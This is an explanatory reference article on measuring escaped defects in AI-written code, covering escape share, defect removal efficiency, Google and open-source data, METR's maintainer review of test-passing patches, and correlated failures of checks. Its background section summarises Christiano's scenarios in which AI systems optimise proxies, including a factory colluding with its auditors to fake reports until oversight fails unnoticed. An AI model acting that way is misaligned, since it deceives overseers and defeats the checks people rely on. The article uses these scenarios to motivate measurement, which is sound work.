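# Defining the hidden-defect gap in AI-written code: escaped defects and review effort

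## Background: software defects, checks and review by people

The hidden-defect gap is a proposed measure of the extent to which defects in AI-written software get past the checks meant to catch them. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and people have limited time to read it, so it is hard to tell whether the code that reaches users is getting better or worse. Any such measure has to build on older ideas in software engineering about what a defect is, how teams look for defects, and what happens to the ones they miss.

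Here, a defect is a fault in code that makes it behave contrary to what its users or owners need, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The usual professional definition is narrower. The glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, defines a defect as an imperfection in a piece of work that fails to meet its requirements or specifications. If a specification tells a payroll program to round every payment down, and the employer never wanted that, the program meets its specification but still underpays people. It has a defect only in the wider sense. The board's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) nevertheless includes checking whether a system meets its users' needs, as well as its written requirements, as part of testing. A drawback of the wider definition is that careful people can disagree about what users need.

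The syllabus also separates errors, defects and failures. A person makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the code, and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs. Some defects cause a failure every time, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. Hidden defects are hard to count largely because users notice and report failures, not the defects themselves.

### From author to release

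Google has documented in unusual detail how it changes code, and the order of its steps is common. An author, who may now be an AI system, edits some code and uploads a snapshot of the change to a review tool. According to *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's tool of that name, the upload starts static analysis, in which programs inspect the code without running it. The author reads the findings, tidies the change and sends it to one or more reviewers. That request starts the automated tests, which run the code and compare its behavior with what the test's writer expected. Because tests use a lot of computing, Google runs them when the author asks for review and again at the end, but skips them for the snapshots in between.

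Reviewers then read the lines that the change adds and removes, and write comments. The author answers or revises, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer approves. If no blocking check fails, the author commits the change to the shared codebase. In an emergency, an author can commit first and get the review afterwards. Another tool later packages a series of committed changes into a release, the version that goes to users.

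Human review at Google was fairly light even before AI wrote much code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. In a survey, 44 developers each answered questions about one recent change, and only two said that the review comments had found a bug. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss things, since most changes of that size probably had no bug to find. But the survey result fits with the handbook written by Google's engineers, which puts more weight on keeping code understandable than on catching faults, so only part of the time spent on review goes to looking for defects.

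AI review is the newer step. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the code-hosting site GitHub reports that its Copilot reviewer does more than one in five of the reviews on the site. Over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval). Anthropic describes a more expensive version in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several AI agents search a change in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, rank the remaining problems by severity and post comments, all in about 20 minutes on average. A person still has to approve the change. After Anthropic began using the system on its own code, the share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms but not how many real defects the agents miss, which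 is what matters for hidden defects.

Tests, static analysis, AI review and human review are all checks, meaning steps that can reveal a defect before release. Any of them can miss a defect. When a test does, the ISTQB glossary calls the result a *false negative result*. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, and the lack of a comment does not show whether the change is sound or the review missed a defect. The first principle of testing in the ISTQB syllabus is that tests can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

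### The ledger of defects

An escape is a defect that is still undetected at release. Every check that the team ran has missed it. With that term in place, every defect has somewhere to go in a simple ledger, which is this reference's own:

defects introduced = caught and fixed + found but left unfixed + escaped

escaped = found later + still unknown

The first entry covers defects that the team finds and removes at any step before release. The second covers defects that the team knew about but released anyway, perhaps because they were minor or the deadline was close. GitHub collects data that help distinguish the two by tracking whether authors resolve the issues Copilot flags before merging a change. Teams don't need a new measure to discover known defects, though these can still do a lot of harm.

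In an invented example, a team introduces 100 defects in a year's work. It catches and fixes 70, knowingly releases 5, and misses 25. Over the following year, users report 15 of the 25. The team can now list 90 defects, but the other 10 are in nobody's records, so the team can't know how many remain.

A repair sometimes introduces another defect, which gets its own entry in the ledger. An escaped defect still counts as an escape after someone finds and repairs it. The security firm SRLabs, in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, warns that counts of reported vulnerabilities are a poor measure of impact if the fixes are never released. In the ledger, a report only moves a defect from "still unknown" to "found later", and users are no safer until someone ships the fix.

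Real data fill in only some of the entries. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) searched the history of open-source projects for bug fixes and linked them to the matching bug reports. They then sorted the defects into those caught before release and those that escaped. They treated a report with steps to reproduce the problem and details of the user's system as a sign of an escape, and mention of a failing test as a sign of an earlier catch. If the labels and text were unclear, they checked whether the reporter belonged to the project, and they dropped cases with conflicting signals. The final dataset had 7,128 escapes and 186,392 defects caught before release.

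It is tempting to divide these numbers and conclude that 3.7% of defects escape. That would be a mistake. The sorting rules threw out ambiguous cases, probably not evenly, and the data hold only defects that someone eventually found and fixed. Anything left unfixed or still unknown is missing. (The study had a different aim, which was to compare escapes with other defects. It found escapes concentrated in older code that developers change often.)

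Review effort is the number of human hours spent examining code before release, per thousand lines. It can be measured, at least where the tools keep good logs. Sadowski and colleagues grouped actions on the same change into a single review session if no more than 10 minutes passed between one action and the next. They added up the sessions and found that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Converting that figure into review effort also requires the number of lines reviewed in the same weeks.

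Search effort is the work that people and machines spend looking for defects after release. It determines how many escapes become known but doesn't affect how many there were, so a rise in known escapes can mislead. Anthropic describes a case in which its AI reviewer, while examining a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage system, found an older defect in adjacent code that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys at every sync. If that code had already been released, the discovery added one to the count of known escapes even though the software had not become any worse.

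### Where the worry comes from

Teams have always released defects. The reason to want a new measure now is an argument about AI in general, made by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes. It helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as actually preventing crime, where people have to understand what they are doing and why it should work. Machine learning, he argued, will widen this difference, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score well.

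People steer companies and governments by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Christiano expected these proxies to diverge over time from what people care about. In this scenario, people notice and improve the proxies for a while, but eventually that work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In a reply under the post, Christiano (2019) added that things could still look fine on video at that point, and that seeing the problem would require understanding facts beyond human comprehension.

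*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) turns the argument into a narrative. AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and their designs become too complex to assess, so people come to "just evaluate these things by results". Early failures can be fixed. When a factory colludes with its auditors to produce a great quarterly report with no revenue behind it, people start to penalise any audit that later needs correcting, audit the auditors and add more sensors. But better sensors depend on good new ideas about what to look for, and people are slow to come up with them. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows the failure.

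Christiano writes very little about software in either piece. He never mentions software defects in the 2019 post, where his examples are crime, profit, persuasion and legislation. In the 2021 story, AI assistants help write code, and security vulnerabilities in the sensors are part of the final breakdown. He proposes no measure in either piece. He also did not offer the story as a forecast; he called it informal and said the outcome was worse than he expected. In the 2019 comments, his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

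The extension of Christiano's argument to software is this reference's own. Passing tests, approved reviews and low numbers of bug reports are easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether the software does what people need, and this gets harder as there is more code to read. In Christiano's version, proxies fail because they are strongly optimised. Hidden defects could accumulate without such optimisation, through ordinary mistakes that arrive faster than people can read the code. A growing gap would therefore only weakly support his larger argument.

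Carl Shulman disputed this argument in a comment on the 2019 post. He thought the halfway state was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. In software, the counterpart is AI review, and the gap need not grow if AI systems find defects as fast as other AI systems create them. Christiano made an opposing point in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. People who deploy AI in a domain today often have to understand that domain well, but he expected the work of understanding to be automated too. A team that relies on AI review has already started to automate that work, and it needs some way to know how good the AI reviewer is.

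### Why software is a good place to look

Software is a convenient early case partly because so much of the work is recorded. Google's review tool logs every time a developer opens a change, comments or approves. Version control, the system that stores successive versions of code, keeps both the faulty version and the repaired one, which let Cotroneo and colleagues reconstruct thousands of old defects. The standard dashboards are less helpful. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) announced two new metrics for customers, the number of merged pull requests Copilot had reviewed and their median time to merge, but a team could improve both while its escaped defects increased.

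Defects tend to surface because people run the software and complain when it fails, but this can take a long time. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes an ecosystem of people who hunt for unknown security flaws in mature, widely used software, some of it written decades ago. Recent code has had less time to fail, so it will usually seem to have fewer defects than it does.

More than 90% of developers report using AI coding tools, according to an IT Brief New Zealand article on a study by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. At Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in a year and review became a bottleneck. Cotroneo and colleagues quote an analysts' prediction that by 2027 a quarter of all escaped defects will result from a lack of human oversight of AI-generated code. Testing that prediction would require a proper count of escaped defects.

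### What a definition has to settle

"Hidden-defect gap" is not an established metric. SRLabs uses the related phrases "verification bottleneck" and "trust gap" to describe a problem, but doesn't define a measure for it. The closest standard measure is the defect detection percentage, which appears with "escaped defect" in ISTQB's *Glossary 3.2 GA Release Notes*. It is the number of defects found by one stage of testing, divided by that number plus all the defects found afterwards by any means. It excludes defects that nobody ever finds, so it can rise simply because users notice fewer. Suppose testing finds 80 defects and users later report 20, which gives 80%. If less observant users had reported only 5, the result would be about 94% without any change in the testing.

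A usable definition of the gap must specify a numerator, a denominator, and what change counts as growth. The numerator could be the defects that escaped the checks a team happened to run, or those that would escape even if it ran every check it had. The denominator could be all the defects introduced, the lines of code, or the hours that people spend on review. If a team doubles its output with the same care, it will release about twice as many hidden defects, while its checks will catch the same share as before. Whether its gap has grown depends on the numerator and denominator chosen.

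## Defect rate and escape share answer different questions

A team can release fewer hidden defects by writing better code or by checking it better, but counting escaped defects alone doesn't show which happened. Telling them apart requires three numbers for the same code: the number of defects introduced (N), the number that escape (E), and the size of the code in thousands of lines (L). These letters are specific to this reference, but the ratios formed from them have long been in use.

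defect rate = N / L

escape share = E / N

escaped density = E / L = (N / L) × (E / N)

The defect rate depends on who or what wrote the code, while the escape share depends on the checks and on how hard the defects are to find. Escaped density is the product of the two.

N is hard to determine because it includes defects that nobody has found, and it also depends on where the counting starts. *Between the Commits* (2026) uses session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by Anthropic's AI, Claude, to find cases where Claude wrote something, found it wrong and corrected it before committing. The program itself was wrong in four cases, or 3.8% of the times Claude generated code, and the tests were wrong in eight, or 7.6%. With so few cases, the percentages are rough. Commit histories don't record such corrections, and no comparable figure exists for people, who also fix many slips before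 committing.

If one team counts those early slips and another doesn't, the first will have a higher defect rate and a lower escape share, even if the code and checks are identical. Both teams will have the same escaped density, because N cancels out. Teams can compare rates or shares only if they start counting at the same point.

Lines of code cause trouble too. Kan, in *Software Quality Metrics Overview*, reports that counts of physical lines and counts of instructions can differ by as much as 500% for the same program. He recommends that teams compare their figures with their own history. (Kan's "defect rate" mostly refers to defects found after release, so it corresponds to escaped density here.)

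### From Fagan's inspections to defect removal efficiency

The escape share descends from a measure IBM was using in the 1970s. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan described formal inspections, in which a team of about four people checks a design or a piece of code for errors. He defined an inspection's error detection efficiency as the number of errors it finds divided by the number in the product beforehand, expressed as a percentage.

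One of Fagan's examples is a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests, which exercise small parts of a program separately, found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use turned up none. The inspections therefore had an efficiency of 38/46, or 82%. The known escape share was zero, not 18%, because the unit tests caught all the other errors that were found. Fagan's efficiency figure measures one check, whereas the escape share covers all the checks that a team runs before release.

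Capers Jones, who had also worked at IBM, promoted a version of the defect detection percentage that covers the whole of development. This measure, called defect removal efficiency, is the percentage of defects that a team finds and repairs before release. According to Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, many top companies had used it since the 1960s. In a later article with the same title, Jones (2011) counts the defects that customers report in the first 90 days after release. An international benchmarking group stops counting after 30 days, so its figures are higher.

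Defect removal efficiency is one minus the escape share if the team fixes everything it finds. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter of *The Economics of Software Quality* by Jones and Bonsignour (2011), points out that teams often don't. The invented team in the background section, which fixed 70 of its 100 defects and missed 25, had an escape share of 25% but a removal efficiency of 70%. If the team used only the 90 defects it could list a year later, it would calculate an efficiency of 78%.

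In 2011 Jones estimated that US projects removed about 85% of defects before delivery on average, and that the best removed more than 99%. Those figures are old, and the average is a poor benchmark for code because it includes defects in requirements, designs and user documents. His approximate averages by origin, from more than 13,000 projects, were 95% for coding defects, 85% for design defects, 77% for requirements defects and 70% for "bad fixes", the new defects that people introduce while repairing old ones. The implied escape share therefore ranged from 5% to 30% depending on the kind of defect, again assuming that teams fixed what they found.

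### The same team in two different years

The following example is this reference's own. A team adopts AI coding tools between Year 1 and Year 2 and triples its output.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 300,000 | tripled |
| Defects introduced | 1,000 | 1,500 | up by half |
| Escapes | 100 | 300 | tripled |
| Defect rate, per thousand lines | 10 | 5 | halved |
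| Escape share | 10% | 20% | doubled |
| Escaped density, per thousand lines | 1 | 1 | unchanged |

The AI writes much better code, as measured by the defect rate, but the checks now miss twice as large a fraction of the defects. If this fraction, the escape share, had stayed at 10%, the team would have released 150 hidden defects in Year 2, or 0.5 per thousand lines. Instead, its rise canceled out the whole benefit of the better code.

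Escaped density is unchanged, but there are now 300 new hidden defects a year, up from 100. Kan argues that customers care less about the density than about the total number of defects that might affect their business. In his hypothetical example, a release with 20,000 new or changed lines and 1.8 defects per thousand lines gives customers 36 new defects. If the next release has 30,000 such lines, the density must fall to 1.2 to keep the number at 36. By the same arithmetic, a team that triples its output must cut escaped density by two thirds to keep the number of escaped defects the same.

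The tripled total is less alarming if three times as much code does three times as many useful things, but line counts are an unreliable guide to usefulness. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, warns that code generators can produce a lot of code and distort measures based on size. Suppose the team's 300,000 lines do only twice as much as the 100,000 lines did. Escapes per unit of useful function would then have risen by half, even though the escaped density had not changed.

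### When the mix of defects changes

The escape share can double because the checks have got worse, or because the author has stopped making the mistakes that were easy to catch.

In another example made up for this reference, a team introduces 1,000 defects, of which 800 are easy to find and 200 are hard. The checks miss 2% of the easy defects and 42% of the hard ones, so 16 easy and 84 hard defects escape. The escape share is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The team then switches to an AI that avoids 600 of the easy defects and none of the hard ones. The checks still miss 2% of the easy defects and 42% of the hard ones, so 4 easy and 84 hard defects escape. The escape share is now 88 of 400, or 22%.

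No check got worse, and 12 fewer defects reached users, yet the escape share more than doubled. The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

overall escape share = sum over defect types of (type's fraction of all defects × escape share for that type)

Easy defects fell from 80% of the total to 50%, so the 42% figure for hard defects got more weight. RIT's slides similarly note that prevention lowers the number of defects in released software but does not show up in removal effectiveness (another name for removal efficiency).

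The opposite can also happen, and is probably more dangerous. If the AI had added 1,000 easy defects to the original 1,000, the checks would have missed 36 easy defects and 84 hard ones. The share that escaped would have fallen from 10% to 6% while the number of escapes rose from 100 to 120. A team watching only the overall share would have thought its results had improved.

Counting defects without regard to severity creates the same problem. An AI reviewer can produce a great many trivial complaints, and if each one counts as a defect caught, the escape share falls without making anyone safer. For this reason, RIT's slides advise leaving minor and cosmetic defects out of most measures.

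Teams should therefore report escape shares separately for each type and severity of defect. A team that wants one overall number can hold the mix fixed by applying this year's share for each type to last year's mix of types. In the example with 600 fewer easy defects, this gives 10% in both years, which is correct because the checks performed as before.

One drawback of splitting the data is that the counts get small. RIT's slides recommend printing the counts alongside the percentages, so that readers see 32/77 and not just 42%. Splitting also doesn't remove the mix effect entirely, since some defects within any type are harder to find than others.

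### How AI and human defects differ

This would matter little if AI systems and people made the same kinds of mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares their mistakes, starting with 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that people had written for open-source Python, Java and C projects. The researchers gave three AI models the description and opening line of each function and had them write their own versions. They then ran static analysers on every version and sorted the warnings by the kind of change that would remove them.

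Human and AI-written code drew quite different types of warnings. In Java, about 48% of the warnings on human code concerned the algorithm, often because a function had too many branches. The most common warnings on Java code from the DeepSeek-Coder model were for values that should have been constant and for leftover debugging output. All three models also tended to write functions with unused inputs. In C, unused inputs made up 8% of the warnings on human code and between 12% and 32% of those on the models' code.

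The security warnings for C code are more directly relevant to escapes. Human code had 29,164 warnings for classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, while the models' code had between 14,231 and 22,454. But the models' code had more warnings for race conditions, faults that depend on the exact timing of events, with between 3,739 and 6,593 compared with 3,089 for human code. Tests often miss race conditions because the timing that triggers them may not occur during the test. A shift from overflows to race conditions could therefore raise the escape share even if the checks stayed the same.

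However, an analyser warning is not a confirmed defect. Nearly half of the 429,247 warnings on human Python came from one rule against using parts of a program that are internal by convention, and experienced programmers often break that rule on purpose. Without those warnings, the human total drops to about 227,000, not far above the 185,110 for OpenAI's model. Improta and colleagues inspected a random sample of warnings and found no systematic errors in them, but they did not estimate how many were false alarms or test whether the functions worked.

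Static analysis found every item in these counts, so a team running the same analysers would have seen all of them before release. The comparison is therefore evidence about the mix of defects that authors introduce, but not direct evidence about which ones escape.

The comparison also depends on whether warnings are counted per function or per line. In C, OpenAI's model drew 15% fewer warnings than people did for the same set of functions, but its functions averaged 14.5 lines, against 26.4 for the human ones. That works out to roughly 47 warnings per thousand lines for the model and 30 for people (this reference's own calculation from the warning totals and average lengths). Some of the difference in length is probably due to missing work, since the researchers think the models left out things like error handling and input checks.

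The three sets of models are also old. The Python and Java samples from OpenAI came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. So Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen from those where the older models had done badly. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, but about a fifth shorter in C. Its code drew 933 warnings and the human code drew 947, with a similar mix of types. But Claude's code had at least one security warning on 30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for human code. The difference was clearest in Python, where Claude's code had 26 warnings for letting outsiders run commands on the machine and human code had 8.

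*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also found distinct defect profiles in Python and Java, but the two versions share much of their data and shouldn't count as independent support. If the mix of defects shifts this much from one model to the next, a team that upgrades its AI can expect its overall escape share to change even if its checks stay the same.

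### More friction and fewer reverts at Google

The best evidence so far from code in real use comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools recorded whether a person or an AI had produced each piece of text as it entered the code, so the researchers did not have to infer authorship afterwards. Across the major languages, the AI share of code with known authorship rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026.

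The 3.52 million changes cover all languages, but the quality comparisons cover only C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. The table gives the figures for AI-generated changes relative to human ones.

| Outcome | AI relative to human |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block the change until someone resolves them | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
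| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Attempts to submit | 1.07 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Findings from sanitizers (tools that watch running code for errors such as misuse of memory) | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

A build failure means the automated process that assembles the software failed. A revert means someone undid a change after it was merged into the shared codebase. The AI-generated changes had more problems before merging and slightly fewer afterwards. Tran and colleagues conclude that the existing checks and reviewers catch fatal errors before or immediately during deployment.

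In terms of the formulas, this hints that the AI introduces more defects without increasing the number that escape, which would mean a lower escape share for AI code. That is encouraging and a reasonable guess for severe defects at Google, but it falls short of proof for several reasons.

Reverts mainly capture acute failures. Engineers undo a change within hours if it crashes a service. But a change that miscalculates a figure for a few customers each month may go unnoticed for a year, and whoever finds the error will probably write a fix and leave the original change in place. Tran and colleagues found that, over the year, functions written mostly by AI increased their use of processing power about 5% more than human-written functions did, and their use of memory about 8% more. Whether wasted computing counts as a defect depends on what the owners need, but it got through tests, analysis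 and review without causing more reverts.

AI changes are also larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33, and the table compares whole changes. Reviewers have more to object to in a change with 2.7 times as many lines. Dividing 1.92 by 2.7 suggests that AI code attracted about 0.7 times as many blocking threads per line as human code. This is this reference's own calculation, and it is crude because the ratio of two medians is not the ratio of two totals, but it casts doubt on the first half of the hint. The researchers did count the analysers' warnings about correctness and safety per thousand lines, and these were 6% lower in AI code. So the AI may have introduced more defects per change but fewer per line. Adjusting for size makes the low revert figure look even better.

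Not every blocking thread concerns a defect either, since Google's reviewers put weight on readability. Warnings about maintainability were 8% more common in AI code, and warnings about efficiency were 23% more common. Some of the extra review comments could be about these problems.

Finally, Tran and colleagues' comparisons are observational and don't adjust for other differences. Engineers choose when to use AI and may choose it for easier tasks. AI changes contained a larger proportion of new code (a median of 83%, against 60%), which may be less likely than edits to old code to break something people already rely on. The data also combine a year of different models, from simple autocompletion to agents, so bad results from an early model could hide good results from a later one, or the reverse. In a separate experiment on 50 C++ functions, specific feedback about inefficient habits reduced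 the targeted warnings by 11%, so at least some of the differences come from how people set up the tools.

Data from open-source projects show a similar pattern for reverts. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that developers reverted 1.1% of commits made by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. The census also traced more than 60 million bug fixes to earlier commits. For all three agents it examined, AI commits were less often the apparent cause than human commits. The tracing relied on a shortcut based on which files a fix changed, which agreed with the standard line-by-line method in 99% of the 357 cases compared.

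*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a smaller difference between merged pull requests from agents and from people. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain a commit that later needed a bug fix, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four stages of development.

None of the three studies, which use different methods, found more problems after AI code was merged. But the figures include only known defects, so the figures will make AI-written code look better than it is if people understand it less well or look at it less closely once it is running. The open-source studies also don't count the defects that authors and checks removed before the merge, so they provide evidence about escaped defects but can't establish the escape share.

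## What it means to escape every available check

A defect can reach users because no check could reveal it, or because nobody ran the check that would have. The escape share in the previous section, called the applied escape share here, doesn't separate these cases because it counts every defect that got past the checks the team ran. The full escape share is the share of defects that would still escape if the team ran every available check, with a stated amount of human review.

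In a hypothetical example, a team introduces 1,000 defects, and 300 of them escape the checks it ran. Available checks that nobody ran would have caught 210 of those 300.

applied escape share = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

full escape share = (300 − 210) / 1,000 = 9%

The full share counts only defects that every available check would miss, while the applied share also counts defects that escaped because the team didn't use a check it had. The team could have caught the 210 defects with tools it already had, but it needs better checks or more human review to catch the other 90. If hurried teams start skipping tests that work, the applied share will rise and the full share won't. Christiano worried about problems that people can't see even when they look, so a rise in the applied share alone would be poor evidence for that worry.

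More human review might reveal some of the 90. The undetectable share is what would remain however long people read the code. If unlimited reading would reveal 50 of the 90, the undetectable share is 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Teams can't observe this share directly because they can't read forever. It is best treated as a floor that the full share approaches as review hours increase.

The team can estimate the 210 fairly easily by running the skipped checks on a sample of released code and counting the defects found. Estimating the total of 1,000 is harder and requires either planted defects or a method such as capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many defects they all missed.

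### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Coding benchmarks often rely on automated tests alone, so they are a convenient place to study what happens when someone adds a missing check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch and, if not, gave their main reason.

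The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for strict or inconsistent reviewers. METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

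Maintainers rejected half of the test-passing patches, but that rate overstates hidden defects because it includes patches rejected only for poor code quality. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, because it broke other code, or because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two reasons are defects, but the third is usually a matter of style, since such code can still do what its users and owners need. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors, though the mix of reasons varied between models. When METR compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the later Claude 4 Opus, it found that much of the progress came from patches that went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as their only problem.

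The functional rejections are like the 210 in the example because they passed the tests but not human review, which was also an available check. METR's maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the AI agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be quite different now.

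### "Available" needs a price and a date

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, which a computer can verify, that a program meets its specification. It can cover cases that no test would reach. If every conceivable proof counts as an available check, the full escape share becomes very small for almost any program, including programs whose owners could never have paid for the proof. (It doesn't become zero. A proof would approve the payroll program from the background section, which follows its specification and underpays people.)

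The definition needs a price limit, which should cover computing, fees and human review hours. AI review can be cheap by this standard. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the review added about $0.25 per problem, or roughly $1.40 for each additional correct program. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed fewer of them, but each additional correct program cost only about $0.95.

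Besides the fees, checks take up people's time because somebody has to deal with the false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether code meets its requirements, and found that detailed prompts can lead them to report errors that don't exist. This suggests that asking an AI reviewer to try harder may take up more of people's time without catching more defects. Tests raise false alarms too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests written to validate one particular change in a pull request can be too strict and may reject a different solution that works.

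The date matters because more checks become available over time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from the 1960s, when a programmer with a problem might show a colleague a printout, to the present, when automated tests and analysers examine most changes before a person does. When Google added the static analyser FindBugs to its review process, developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. Those defects were already in the code, but it would have been unfair to blame anyone for not running FindBugs before it existed. AI reviewers are changing the available checks much faster. OpenAI says that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect now than they were even a short time ago.

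A complete statement of the full share might read "9%, using checks available on 1 December 2026, at up to $50 and two hours of human review per thousand lines". The limits are somewhat arbitrary, but two teams can compare their results if they use the same ones.

### Frozen and updated sets of checks

A team comparing one year with another can keep using the same set of checks or add new ones as they become available. Here are invented results for code from two years.

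| Full escape share | Code written in 2026 | Code written in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set: the checks of 2026 | 9% | 14% |
| Updated set: the checks of the same year as the code | 9% | 7% |

Here, the frozen set of checks misses 14% of the newer defects, which shows that the code is getting harder to check. The new tools in the updated set more than make up for the harder defects. A team that tracked only the updated set would not notice how much it had come to depend on new tools, and its results could get worse quite suddenly if progress in those tools stalled for a year.

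The escaped share may rise under the frozen set only because authors have stopped making the easy mistakes, as described in the previous section, so teams should report the escaped density alongside it.

Freezing is also difficult in practice. Tests for one program rarely work on another, so a team has to freeze its procedure for writing tests rather than the tests themselves. An AI reviewer from an outside company may change or disappear, and human reviewers learn. It is probably enough to keep fixed analysers, written instructions for reviewers, and a fixed AI model that the team can run itself, and to accept that human review will change over time.

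METR's study offers a little evidence that tests are becoming a less reliable guide to whether maintainers will accept code. Across successive models, the test pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainer acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the trend only suggestive.

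Even a firm trend of this kind would be easy to misread. Suppose the pass rate on tests rose from 40% to 80% while acceptance rose from 20% to 50%. The difference would grow from 20 to 30 percentage points, but maintainers would accept 62.5% of the patches that pass, up from 50%, so the tests would be a better guide to what maintainers accept.

### Why a second check catches less than expected

The full share depends on how many defects get past all the checks together. Multiplying the checks' miss rates is not enough to calculate this. If two checks each miss 20% of defects, 4% will escape both only if a defect that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

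Suppose instead that 80% of defects are easy to catch and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard to catch and each check misses 80% of them. These numbers are also this reference's own.

each check alone = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20%

both checks = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 13%

The share of defects that escapes both checks is the average of the products of each defect's miss probabilities, not the product of the average miss probabilities. The first check removes nearly all the easy defects, so four fifths of the defects that reach the second check are hard, and the second check misses 65% of all the defects that reach it. A third check of the same kind would reduce the escaping share only to about 10%, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.8%.

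The mathematics comes from research on N-version programming, a different use of redundancy in which several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how often such versions would fail together. For each possible input, they considered the fraction of programmers whose programs would get it wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of that fraction over all inputs, and the chance that two such programs both fail on the same input is the average of its square.

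The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. Two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, because they share the same conditions, even though neither coin influences the other. In the example with easy and hard defects, the variance of the miss probability is 9 percentage points, the difference between 13% and 4%.

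A small departure from independence can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Because some inputs in their example are harder than others, it would take seventeen.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 (this reference's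 own calculation from the published rates). About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

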